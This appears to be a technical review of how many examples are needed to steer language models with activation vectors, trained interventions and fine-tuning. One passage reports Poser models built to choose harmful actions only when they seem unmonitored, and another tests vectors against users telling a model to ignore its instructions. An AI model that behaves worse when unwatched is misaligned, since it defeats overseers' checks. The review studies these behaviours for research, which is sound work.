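Small samples also make results hard to repeat. Two vectors computed from separate sets of n pairs have an expected cosine similarity of 1/(1 + k/n), which is 0.5 when k = 25 and each set has 25 pairs. When Braun used between 5 and 30 pairs, the variation among vectors from the same prompt format hid the differences between formats.

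The vectors settled much faster when Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the trait before each question and recorded the activation just before the model would answer. For most datasets, ten such pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference vector, which implies a k of about 1. However, vectors from these prompts steered no better than the original ones. All the positive prompts in a dataset share an instruction, so their activations are probably similar partly because their text is similar. Fast convergence shows that the pairs are consistent, but not that their average controls the behaviour.

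### From a better vector to better behaviour

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) measured how the number of pairs affects the model's answers. They steered Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters towards traits such as honesty, extraversion and power-seeking, and counted how often the models chose the answer matching the trait on held-out multiple-choice questions. Vectors from 160 pairs worked almost exactly as well as vectors from the full training set, which was five times as large. In a finer test with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 89 pairs, performance levelled off at around 80 to 100 pairs.

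This fits the arithmetic, since with k = 25, going from 100 pairs to 800 raises the cosine only from 0.89 to 0.98. A change of that size might easily not show up in a count of multiple-choice answers. The measure also has a ceiling, as Hao and colleagues note, because a model that is already honest 95% of the time can improve by at most five percentage points.

They also tested the steered models on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, with a steering strength of +2. Their table is headed "degradation", but negative numbers are losses and positive numbers are gains. The accompanying text confirms this, since it gives 89 pairs as best for the smaller model and 55 for the larger one.

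| Pairs | Llama 3 8B: change in MMLU score (%) | Llama 3 70B: change in MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
| 8 | +3.3 | −12.4 |
| 13 | +3.6 | −9.3 |
| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 34 | +3.4 | −8.4 |
| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

Most of the damage disappears within the first five pairs, while steering itself keeps improving until 80 to 100. Over those first five pairs, the larger model's loss in exam score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, as does the squared length of the noise. The match may be a coincidence, because exam scores need not depend on noise in this way. Beyond five pairs, the larger model still loses 7 to 14%, with no clear trend, probably because more data removes the harm done by noise but not the harm done by the steering direction itself.

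The small gains for the 8B model are probably not real improvements. The part of MMLU that Hao and colleagues used has only 285 questions, so the gains amount to about ten answers at most. Even at a strength of 1, steering the 8B model also worsened another measure, the probability it assigned to the unsteered model's answers, on almost every topic. Oddly, the 70B model lost more on MMLU than the 8B model at every sample size, although it stayed coherent at higher strengths in the researchers' other tests.

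Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied how dataset size and steering strength interact. They computed vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, normally from 100 texts that showed each behaviour and 100 that did not. As they raised the strength from 1 to 20, the behaviour usually became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Vectors from small datasets did best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose, and the text collapsed only at higher strengths.

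This is what we would expect if extra pairs reduce the unrelated push. Bas and Novak also saw the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrink as they added data, as the formula predicts, because noise inflates the length of a vector computed from few pairs. The published curve for dataset size covers only one behaviour, a "Vegan" persona, so it illustrates the effect but does not estimate it for all 50 behaviours.

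### Choosing a layer without more examples

Step 5 of the procedure can take many trials. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried 22 layers and five strengths, which makes 110 combinations for each behaviour and model. They then tested a shortcut that uses only the training pairs. For each layer, it projects the activations onto the steering direction and computes

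d′ = (distance between the two group averages) / (typical standard deviation within a group).

A high d′ means that the texts with and without the behaviour hardly overlap along the direction. Braun found that d′ predicts which datasets respond well to steering. Hundia and colleagues tried only the three layers with the highest d′. On multiple-choice questions, these layers gave a median of 97% of the best possible improvement, and the search covered 15 combinations instead of 110.

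Bas and Novak also found that the method still works on newer models. With 300 training pairs, steering raised the share of answers showing a preference for immediate rewards from 24% to 98% in Gemma-2-9B, and the share of hallucinated answers from 28% to 66% in Qwen3.5-9B. Success in increasing hallucination doesn't guarantee that steering can reduce it, which is what the developer in the running example wants. They cite earlier work which found that models are often easier to steer one way than the opposite way.

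The shortcut still requires held-out questions. Hundia and colleagues used 50 of them to choose among the three layers and five strengths, bringing their total to 350 examples. Bas and Novak tested another measure of separation, the raw gap between positive and negative examples, and found no relation between it and the success of steering (a correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours). Unlike d′, the raw gap does not account for the spread within each group, which may explain the different results.

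### Why a well-estimated vector can fail

Tan and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies from one input to the next, in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Some concepts did not respond to steering at all, and some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. The effect depended partly on a trivial detail of the question, which was the token or position of the answer that matched the behaviour (for instance, whether that answer was "A" or "B"). Simple changes to the training data did not solve the problem.

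Braun later repeated the measurement with 250 training pairs for each dataset, more than enough for most vectors to stabilise. Steering made the intended answer less likely, relative to the alternative, on about a third of all inputs. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and was between 9.5% and 22.5% even in the six that responded best. A drop in probability does not always change the answer, so not all of these inputs are failures in the sense of reliability used here. But stronger steering would probably make the intended answer even less likely on these inputs.

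A hypothetical example shows why more data does not help. Suppose the difference in activations between a hedged and a flat answer is a direction u for 60% of questions and −u for the other 40%. The average difference is then 0.2u. If each question responds according to its own difference, adding this vector pushes the model towards hedging on 60% of questions and away from it on the other 40%. With 10,000 pairs, the developer would know the vector almost exactly, but it would still push the model away from hedging on 40% of questions.

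Braun argues that many behaviours are like this, with no single direction that represents them well. In support, Braun found that steering worked less well where the pairs' differences disagreed and where the two groups of activations overlapped along the steering direction. These findings are correlations, as Braun acknowledges, and they come from one model. A third finding is weaker evidence. For the datasets where steering worked poorly, a trained classifier found other directions along which the groups hardly overlapped, which might suggest that averaging had missed the right one. But with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups, whatever the labels mean, and Braun measured the separation on the same activations that had trained the classifier.

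A vector can separate texts with a trait from texts without it very well and still steer the model away from the trait. Torop and colleagues found some vectors like this when they computed difference-in-means vectors for individual attention heads in three recent models. One was a vector for wealth-seeking in a Qwen model. A randomly chosen wealth-seeking text scored higher on it than a randomly chosen text without the trait 97% of the time, yet adding the vector steadily made the model less wealth-seeking. Later heads in the model responded to the added vector as they would to text without the trait.

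Testing for this reaction takes little compute, because it appears before the model has written anything. When steering a head moved later heads away from the trait, Torop and colleagues reversed the sign of that head's vector. In 27 of 30 experiments, this change improved a standard method that steers many heads at once, by between 0.9% and 138%. They had looked for the most strongly reversed vectors for each model and trait, so their results prove that such vectors exist but not that they are common. The underlying problem is that averaging doesn't take into account how a vector affects the output, whereas learning a vector by gradient descent does.

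A vector can also work only on the questions it was computed from. Tan and colleagues found that vectors often carried over to changed prompts, but for several concepts they failed even when the changes were reasonable. They carried over less well when used to produce behaviour the model does not normally show, which is usually the reason for steering it. Hao and colleagues tested vectors from multiple-choice pairs on 540 questions that they wrote, with a model's help, to be more realistic. Some questions were open-ended and some offered a choice. They scored the answers for behaviour and coherence, and found that the vectors made no clear difference.

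Collecting the right kind of example can help a lot. Hundia and colleagues computed new vectors from 128 pairs of full written answers for each behaviour and tested them on open-ended questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hallucination in Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.15 to 0.86. Where they recorded the activations also mattered. For Qwen's survival instinct, averaging over all the tokens of the answer gave a vector that raised the score from 0.39 to only 0.45. Recording a single activation just before the answer, after an instruction to show or avoid the trait, gave a vector that raised it to 0.99. With only the first method, the behaviour would have looked unsteerable. These results are some evidence against Braun's conclusion that better training data cannot fix unreliable steering, although Braun measured effects on individual inputs with multiple-choice questions, while Hundia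 and colleagues measured average scores on written answers.

The type of behaviour also matters. Bas and Novak compared steering with a simple prompt that told the same Llama model which character or trait to adopt, and scored the results from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
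| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They suggest that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the facts and vocabulary that a particular character needs. Admitting uncertainty is closer to a general tendency, which is encouraging for the running example. But steering had severe side effects. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and at least 78.6 with prompts, while coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts. These averages cover all trials, which may include many at steering strengths well above the best one.

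### Cleaning up vectors from small samples

If a vector computed from few pairs is mostly noise, it might be possible to identify the noise and remove it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) try this in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, tends to correspond to something recognisable and comes with a short description.

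Their method starts from an ordinary difference in means and lists the features that are more active in the texts with the behaviour. GPT-4o-mini classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant from its description. When the behaviour is a preference for immediate rewards, for example, "urgency and limited time" is relevant and "numeric values or statistical data" is not. The method subtracts the irrelevant features from the vector, then searches the rest of the dictionary for features with descriptions similar to those of the relevant ones and adds them.

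Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 50 contrastive pairs for each of five behaviours. On average, they found 104 irrelevant features and fewer than 8 relevant ones, and the search added about 10 more. The table shows the share of open-ended answers that displayed the behaviour, averaged over the five behaviours.

| Vector | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 37.6% |
| Difference in means | 45.6% |
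| Irrelevant features removed | 49.2% |
| Relevant features added | 52.8% |
| Both | 56.4% |

Adding features helped twice as much as removing them, so with 50 pairs, missing information seems to have been a bigger problem than noise. The extra information came from the written descriptions, so the method partly replaces examples with a statement of what the developer wants, much like an instruction in a prompt.

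On sycophancy, the refined vector from 10 examples did as well as the plain difference in means from 1,000. If this held for other behaviours, steering would need a hundredth of the data, but Wang and colleagues varied the sample size only for sycophancy. Even with 50 pairs, the refined vector produced sycophantic answers to only 17 of the 50 test questions (34%), compared with 10 (20%) for the plain one.

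The choice of settings probably accounts for part of the gain. The method has three strengths to tune, as well as the number of features to add. Wang and colleagues report corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) results for 25 combinations of two of the strengths. The scores range from 86%, the same as the plain vector, to 98%, the headline figure, and average 90.4%. A developer with only 50 pairs and no further questions for tuning should expect a score nearer the average. The developer also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and training one takes a large amount of text.

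## Steering vectors trained by gradient descent

Unlike averaging, gradient descent starts from what the model writes once the vector is in place. The developer picks a question x and a target answer y, such as "I'm not certain, but it may be Bournemouth", and searches for the vector v that makes the target most likely. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

L(v) = −Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1); h ← h + v)

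The sum runs over the tokens of the target, and h ← h + v means the program adds v to the activations at one layer. If the model gives each token of a ten-token target a probability of 0.1, the loss is 23.0. If steering raises each probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 6.9. The training program calculates how a small change to each number in v would affect the loss, moves v a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

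Trained steering can use the same loss and prompt-completion pairs as fine-tuning, but it freezes the model's weights and adjusts only v. In the typical seven-billion-weight model described earlier, v has 4,096 numbers, or one for every 1.7 million weights. With this loss, the developer also doesn't need flat answers for contrast.

### What a single example can determine

The first training step follows the average of the examples' gradients, where each gradient is the direction that most rapidly raises the probability of that example's target. Suppose the gradient for example i is u + s_i, where u produces hedging on any question and s_i raises the probability of the particular words in that example. If s_i is three times as long as u and differs randomly between examples, the formula from the previous section applies with k = 9. The first step then has a cosine similarity with u of 0.32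 when training on one example and 0.71 when training on nine.

However, a gradient measures how changing the activations would affect the output. A direction that appears in hedged text but doesn't influence what comes next doesn't contribute to the gradient, although it would contribute to a difference in means. One example can therefore be enough if the model already has a direction that produces the behaviour on most questions, and if the part of the trained vector specific to that example has little effect on other questions.

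Training on one example is risky because many different vectors fit it. With 4,096 numbers to adjust and ten tokens to predict, training can succeed by promoting the word "Bournemouth", the opening "I'm", or a general tendency to hedge, and the loss on that example doesn't show which of these the vector does.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) tested how often such vectors generalise. A post about their work, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, describes vectors trained to make a target answer more likely, an unwanted answer less likely, or both. One experiment used Poser, a set of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose between a harmful and a harmless action in fictional scenarios. Some of these models choose the harmful action only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector for one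 such model on a single prompt where the model behaved well. The table shows how often their best vector reversed the model's choice on test prompts.

| Intervention | Prompts where the model normally chooses the harmless action | Prompts where it normally chooses the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector | 93.4% | 15.9% |
| Subtracting the vector | 1.1% | 83.4% |

The 93.4% and 83.4% figures measure intended effects, and the other two measure side effects. This is a strong result for a single example, although the figures come from the best of several vectors, chosen by its test results. Among the vectors with the greatest length, the median one also did well. Poser had tried averaging under the same restriction, using only prompts where the model behaved well, but both adding and subtracting the resulting vector made the model choose the harmful action.

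The vectors' performance depended heavily on the training example. In an experiment on refusals, the best single-example vector worked on nearly all test requests, but only three of 24 vectors worked on more than 70% of them. If one vector in eight is good, a developer has to train 18 to have a 90% chance of getting at least one good vector, and then needs further questions to identify it. The post suggests that a few validation examples may be enough to do so.

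In another experiment, steering changed the wording of a model's answers but not the underlying behaviour. If someone begins Gemma-2-2B's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then give the correct fact. Steering removed phrases like "Just kidding!" from all its answers, but the model still switched to the correct fact. A difference-in-means vector had the same effect, so the problem is not specific to vectors trained by gradient descent. A vector trained on one "I don't know" could similarly change how often the model uses that phrase without matching its use any more closely to the questions the model can't answer.

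### Edits that depend on the activation

A plain steering vector makes the same change to every activation. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, introduced trained edits that depend on the activation. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R defines a small number r of directions, Rh is the activation's current position along them, and Wh + b is a learned target position. The edit moves the activation to that target without changing its components at right angles to those directions. A developer could in principle use this to add hedging to an unhedged answer while barely changing one that is already hedged.

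LoReFT trains R, W and b with the loss above, again keeping the model frozen. For activations of 4,096 numbers and r = 4, one edit has 32,772 trained numbers, about eight times as many as a steering vector. This is still few for fine-tuning, since LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer numbers than LoRA in *ReFT*'s experiments. LoReFT edits only a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the computation it adds does not grow with the length of the answer. The original experiments tested how well LoReFT learns tasks from large datasets, including one of roughly 170,000 commonsense questions, so they give little evidence about how few examples it needs.

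More flexible interventions don't always give better control when trained on a small dataset. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of intervention on 72 examples per concept. On the largest model, with 27 billion weights, plain vectors did much better than the more flexible LoReFT, though they acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings might have helped LoReFT.

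They used AxBench, as does much of the research on trained steering. The model must work a concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", into its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), so scores of 1, 2 and 1 give 1.2. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero.

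### Learning from preferences

The loss used so far makes hedged answers likelier but doesn't directly make flat ones less likely. RePS (reference-free preference steering), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, trains on preference pairs instead. For admitting uncertainty, a pair would be a question with a hedged answer and a flat answer. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives to an answer. RePS computes

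Δ⁺ = β·ℓ(hedged) − ℓ(flat)

and minimises −log σ(Δ⁺), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight β is the difference between the unsteered model's log-probabilities for the flat and the hedged answer, or 1 if that difference is smaller than 1. The less natural the hedged answer is for the model, the more weight it gets.

RePS also uses each pair in reverse. It removes the part of the activation that points along the steering vector, and trains the vector so that the model then prefers the flat answer. An earlier method, BiPO, also trained in both directions but measured each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues argue that this keeps the steered model too close to its usual behaviour, and BiPO did far worse on the same pairs.

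RePS trains a vector both to promote and to suppress a concept, so a developer can suppress the concept by making the vector's strength negative. A written instruction to avoid the concept worked better in ordinary use, but the vector was more robust when users told the model to ignore its instructions. Under this attack, on Gemma-3-12B with 20 concepts such as formatting rules, the vector scored 0.870 for suppression. The written instruction scored 0.427 when placed before the user's message and 0.171 when placed after it.

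RePS uses more data than the 72 pairs per concept. The researchers also chose a steering strength for each concept by judging answers to five further instructions, and they tried 72 combinations of training settings for each method on the smaller models.

### Imitating a prompt

If a written instruction already works, a developer can train an intervention to reproduce its effect. *Steer Like the LLM* does this with PSR (prompt steering replacement). It runs the model on the same answer with and without the instruction, and measures how much the instruction changes the activation at each token. For sycophancy, the change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A constant vector cannot match this pattern, so PSR lets the strength vary:

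h + α·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

The direction z, the weights w and the number c are all learned, for a total of 8,193 numbers per layer when activations have 4,096 dimensions. PSR can be trained to minimise either the squared difference between the steered activations and those that the instruction produced, or the loss from the start of this section, with the prompted model's answers as targets.

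For personality traits, the model wrote ten answers to each of the 100 trait prompts described earlier, which gave up to 1,000 training examples after filtering. Matching activations worked best here. When PSR steered every layer and its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, its trait scores on three models were 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. Steering a single layer gave scores of 60.9 to 74.7.

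Format instructions were harder to imitate. For several types, training hardly reduced the difference in activations, which suggests that one direction per layer cannot reproduce the instruction's effect. Training on the answers themselves worked better for these instructions. Phi-3-mini followed 62.8% of them with single-layer steering trained this way, compared with 29.3% when the steering was trained to match activations and 72.5% with the written instruction. Some failures were unavoidable, because a single intervention trained for "use several sections" cannot take the number of sections as an input. Combining the intervention with the written instruction raised the figure to 89.8% but slightly reduced coherence. A developer who already has a good prompt may therefore gain more by adding steering to it than by replacing it with steering.

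### From 3 to 72 examples

Most of these methods still need someone to choose a steering strength for each behaviour. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains the strength together with the direction. Because the two are multiplied, large training steps in both can make the steering explode, while small steps in both can leave it almost unchanged. The paper's analysis shows that, as models get wider, the learning rates for strength and direction should vary inversely with each other.

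Training settings can matter more than the number of examples. On Gemma-2-2B, vectors trained with the steering strength fixed at 1 scored 0.072 on AxBench. Training the strength as well raised the score to 0.736 with the same 72 examples per concept. The developer still has to search for good learning rates and starting values, but only once for each model and layer.

The paper also proposes the prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), which changes only a few tokens of the prompt, typically the first two and the last two. The model then writes its answer without further steering, though the changed tokens can still affect later ones through attention. PrOSV damaged other abilities much less than full steering, which applies a trained vector at every token. On a short school mathematics test, Qwen2.5-32B scored 97.0% unsteered, 6.6% with full steering and 78.2% with PrOSV. Part of the loss comes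 from strict marking, since steered models sometimes wrote code that would have computed the right answer but got no credit for it. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, PrOSV incorporated concepts much less well than full steering in the Gemma models, but about equally well in the larger Qwen model.

The researchers trained PrOSV on Gemma-2-2B with 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 72 examples for each of ten concepts, using three random seeds. The overall score generally rose with more examples, starting from 0.44 at three, and concept use, instruction following and fluency all improved. In a separate search over settings on the same ten concepts, the best PrOSV with 72 examples scored 0.70, so three examples gave roughly 60% of the full-data score.

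These scores can be converted only roughly into success rates. If every successful answer scored 1.2 and every failure zero, a score of 0.44 would mean that 37% of answers succeeded, and 0.70 would mean 58%. Three examples are a good start, but a developer who needs the behaviour in most answers would want more. The experiment stops at 72 examples, so the score might keep rising beyond that.

### Vectors from a written description

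All the methods so far train a new intervention for each behaviour. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, instead built a separate network that turns descriptions of behaviours into steering vectors, starting from a copy of the model they wanted to steer. Its inputs are a description, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the steered model's activations on the user's question. They trained it on up to 16,000 AxBench descriptions, with 72 prompts for each, to make the desired answers likely. For a new behaviour, a developer writes a description and needs no examples.

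With Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer scored 0.608 on descriptions outside its training set, using one sentence of description per concept. ReFT-r1, an older method that learns a single direction per concept from 72 examples, scored 0.509 on concepts it had trained on. HyperSteer still scored lower than prompting (0.762) and lower than it did on descriptions from its training set (0.742). Each doubling of the number of training descriptions raised its score on new descriptions by roughly the same amount. A version that was given the description but not the user's question scored only 0.373.

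FLAS (flow-based activation steering) changes the activation in several steps. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network v that takes the current activation h, the time t and a description c. Starting from the original activation, the program repeats

h ← h + (T/N)·v(h, t, c)

The activation is moved in N steps, normally three. The network recalculates the direction after every step and for every token, so the activation can follow a curved path. The total time T acts as the steering strength. Training uses the same loss as before, plus a penalty when different descriptions produce similar directions. T varies at random between 0.5 and 2 during training so that developers can adjust it later.

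The researchers trained FLAS on 9, 500, 1,862, 5,458 and about 16,000 concepts and tested each version on 100 concepts absent from all the training sets. With nine training concepts, most scores were near zero. The average score rose at every step, passed the prompting baseline of 0.762 between 1,862 and 5,458 concepts, and reached 1.015 at about 16,000, with no sign of levelling off. With 500 or 1,862 training concepts, raising T made the concept appear considerably more often, so stronger steering partly compensated for less training.

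FLAS beats prompting by a large margin on Gemma-2-2B but by only 0.022 on Gemma-2-9B (1.113 against 1.091). On the 2B model, the choice of 100 test concepts alone could shift the FLAS score by about 0.04 either way. The prompting scores also come from earlier work, and Jin and colleagues had to draw their own unseen concepts because AxBench has not published its list. FLAS may therefore be no better than prompting on the 9B model. It also makes generation about 1.4 to 1.5 times slower.

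AxBench does not check whether answers are true, which matters for a developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty. In one published sample, Gemma had to explain why stars are hard to see from a city, with "numerical references or identifiers" as the concept to include. The model steered by FLAS cited an American government agency for 181,000 artificial lights in the night sky and mentioned "$1,200 in damages". Its answer scored 1.2, although these figures look invented. The prompted answer contained no such numbers and scored zero.

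The unseen concepts also resemble the training concepts, since all of them come from descriptions of features in Gemma models and most concern the content of a text. AxBench rewards a concept whenever it appears, but a model should hedge only when it doesn't know the answer. Success on thousands of topics is therefore weak evidence that a description such as "admits uncertainty when it would otherwise guess" would work as well.

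### The cost per behaviour

HyperSteer and FLAS need examples earlier, to train a network that is then used for new behaviours. With 72 examples for each of 16,000 concepts, the training set has 1,152,000 examples. The table shows this total, and the totals for smaller training sets, divided by the number of new behaviours the network is used for.

| Approach | Examples per behaviour, for 10 behaviours | Examples per behaviour, for 10,000 behaviours |
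|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each, 72 examples | 72 | 72 |
| Network trained on 1,862 concepts | 13,406 | 13 |
| Network trained on 5,458 concepts | 39,298 | 39 |
| Network trained on 16,000 concepts | 115,200 | 115 |

The network is trained on 72 examples per concept. If a separate vector also takes 72 examples, the network needs fewer examples in total only when it is used for more new behaviours than it had training concepts. If three examples are enough for a separate vector, the network has to be used for more than 24 times as many new behaviours as it had training concepts.

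The difference in cost is small when models write the examples. At the $0.0023 per completion that Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, the full training set would cost about $2,650. Spread over ten behaviours, that is $265 each, and over 10,000 it is 27 cents each, compared with 17 cents for a separate vector. If people wrote the answers at $0.50 each, the full set would cost $576,000. That is $57,600 each for ten behaviours and about $58 each for 10,000, compared with $36 for a separate vector.

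The result is similar for computation. Jin and colleagues cite about 666 trillion operations for training one ReFT-r1 vector. Their settings limit FLAS on Gemma-2-2B to 80,000 training steps, with 32 examples per step and 256 tokens per example. At six operations per weight per token, a common rule of thumb, this is at most about 10 million trillion operations, enough to train about 15,000 ReFT-r1 vectors. That is at most about a million trillion operations per behaviour if the total is divided among ten behaviours, and about 1,000 trillion if it is divided among 10,000.

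These calculations assume that one developer does everything, including training the network. If someone else has already released a network for the right model, the developer needs only a description of the new behaviour and questions to test it. But a FLAS network works only with the model it was trained for, so a developer who changes models has to train a new network or wait for someone else to release one.

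## Fine-tuning the weights

Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss as trained steering, but it can adjust billions of weights instead of a few thousand numbers. This lets a model learn more from a large dataset, but also makes it more likely to overfit a small one.

### What one example contributes

Each token of the target answer contributes separately to training. If the model gives a target token probability p, a training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes the other tokens' scores down by the same total. Suppose the target is "I'm not certain, but it may be Bournemouth". If the model gives the opening "I'm" a probability of 0.02 and gives "be" a probability of 0.9 after "it may", the pushes are 0.98 and 0.1. Most of the learning from a prompt-completion pair therefore comes from its unexpected tokens, and an answer the model would have written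 anyway leaves the weights almost unchanged.

LoRA trains two small matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W, and the layer uses W + BA. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. B and A together have only 32,768 if their rank (the number of columns in B and of rows in A) is 4. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and the layer turns an activation h into

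Wh + (a·h)·b

The added term is a steering vector b scaled by a·h, so its strength depends on the activation h. Higher ranks add more such vectors. The examples therefore have to determine both which vectors to add and which inputs to add them on.

Preference optimisation learns from the difference between two answers. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used a common version called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a hedged answer that is preferred to a flat one, it computes

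margin = 0.1 · [log(p(hedged)/p₀(hedged)) − log(p(flat)/p₀(flat))]

and minimises −log σ(margin), where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section. The strength of the push is proportional to σ(−margin). It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the log-probability of the hedged answer has risen by 10 and that of the flat one has fallen by 10, so a pair contributes less as the model learns it. If both answers open with the same words, those words cancel out. The loss also falls if both answers become less likely, as long as the flat one falls faster. Maiya and colleagues added a little of the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer, which counteracts this.

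### What doubling the data buys

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with one to 16 billion weights on translation and summarisation, and fitted the formula

L = A/(X^α · D^β) + E

L is the predicted loss on held-out text, D is the number of prompt-completion pairs, and X is a second factor, such as the number of weights in the model. The exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as X and D grow. A is a constant, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large X and D became. Doubling D multiplies the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by 2^(−β). The table shows the effect of doubling D, calculated from the fitted exponents.

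| Task | Method | β | Cut in reducible loss per doubling | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | Full fine-tuning | 0.15 | 9.9% | 100 times as much |
| English–Chinese translation | Full fine-tuning | 0.14 | 9.2% | 140 times |
| Summarisation | Full fine-tuning | 0.087 | 5.9% | 2,900 times |
| English–German translation | LoRA | 0.081 | 5.5% | 5,200 times |
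| English–Chinese translation | LoRA | 0.025 | 1.7% | over a billion times |
| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.03 | 2.1% | over a billion times |

The total loss falls by even less. For a one-billion-weight model translating between English and German, the formula gives a loss of roughly 1.20 after full fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs and 1.15 after 200,000. Doubling the number of weights instead lowers the loss on this task by the same amount as using 11 times as much data with full fine-tuning, or 22 times as much with LoRA. Raising LoRA's rank made almost no difference.

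The formula is of little use for predicting the effect of the first few hundred examples. Zhang and colleagues used at least 8,000 pairs with LoRA and 100,000 with full fine-tuning. As D approaches zero, the predicted loss becomes infinite, but a model that hasn't been fine-tuned has a finite loss. The constants also vary between models because, according to *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024), the loss after fine-tuning depends on a model's architecture as well as its size. A developer can fit the constants from a handful of training runs. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by varying the amount of data in each domain over five sizes.

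### From loss to behaviour

The training loss is a sum over every token of an answer, but a behaviour can depend on just one. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the first one decides whether it hedges. If training raises the probability of a hedged opening from 5% to 95%, the loss falls by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If training instead makes each of the other 99 tokens 3% more likely, the loss falls by almost as much, 2.93, but the model still hedges only 5% of the time. The loss also measures how well the model continues someone else's answer, whereas in use the model has to continue its own. Ye, Dong and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026).

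In practice, loss and quality often improve together. Zhang and colleagues compared perplexity, a measure based on the loss, with automatic quality scores for translations and summaries. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 in 17 of 24 comparisons, but only −0.18 in one case of full fine-tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found no correlation for open-ended answers, and decided when to stop training by inspecting answers to 50 further prompts.

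*LIMA* made the best-known case for small datasets. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens. People judged its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43% of the time. They concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in their initial training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches them which format to use. Only 13 of the responses in the training data rejected harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts. With so few test prompts, the true rate could be from about 63% to 90%.

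*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested that conclusion by measuring accuracy instead of preference. The researchers fine-tuned base models on up to 10,000 pairs for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of pairs and b varies by model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 1.15. This can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On mathematics and the multi-step questions, formatting improved little after the first 100 pairs, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

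They also trained one Llama model on *LIMA*'s 1,000 pairs and another on 1,000 mathematics pairs. The first solved 14.7% of a set of school problems and the second solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using *LIMA*'s judging prompt, it preferred the first model's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%.

A model probably needs far fewer examples to learn to say "I'm not certain" than to learn which questions call for it. The wording may take 100 pairs to learn.

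### Having a prompted model write the answers

A developer who has an instruction that works can get training data from it without writing any answers. The technique is called context distillation:

1. Write a prompt that asks for the behaviour.
2. Collect questions, without answers.
3. Have the model answer each question with the prompt in its input.
4. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers with the prompt removed.

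*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines context distillation as using the same model as the teacher, which is given the prompt, and as the student, which is not. Other versions use a larger model as the teacher.

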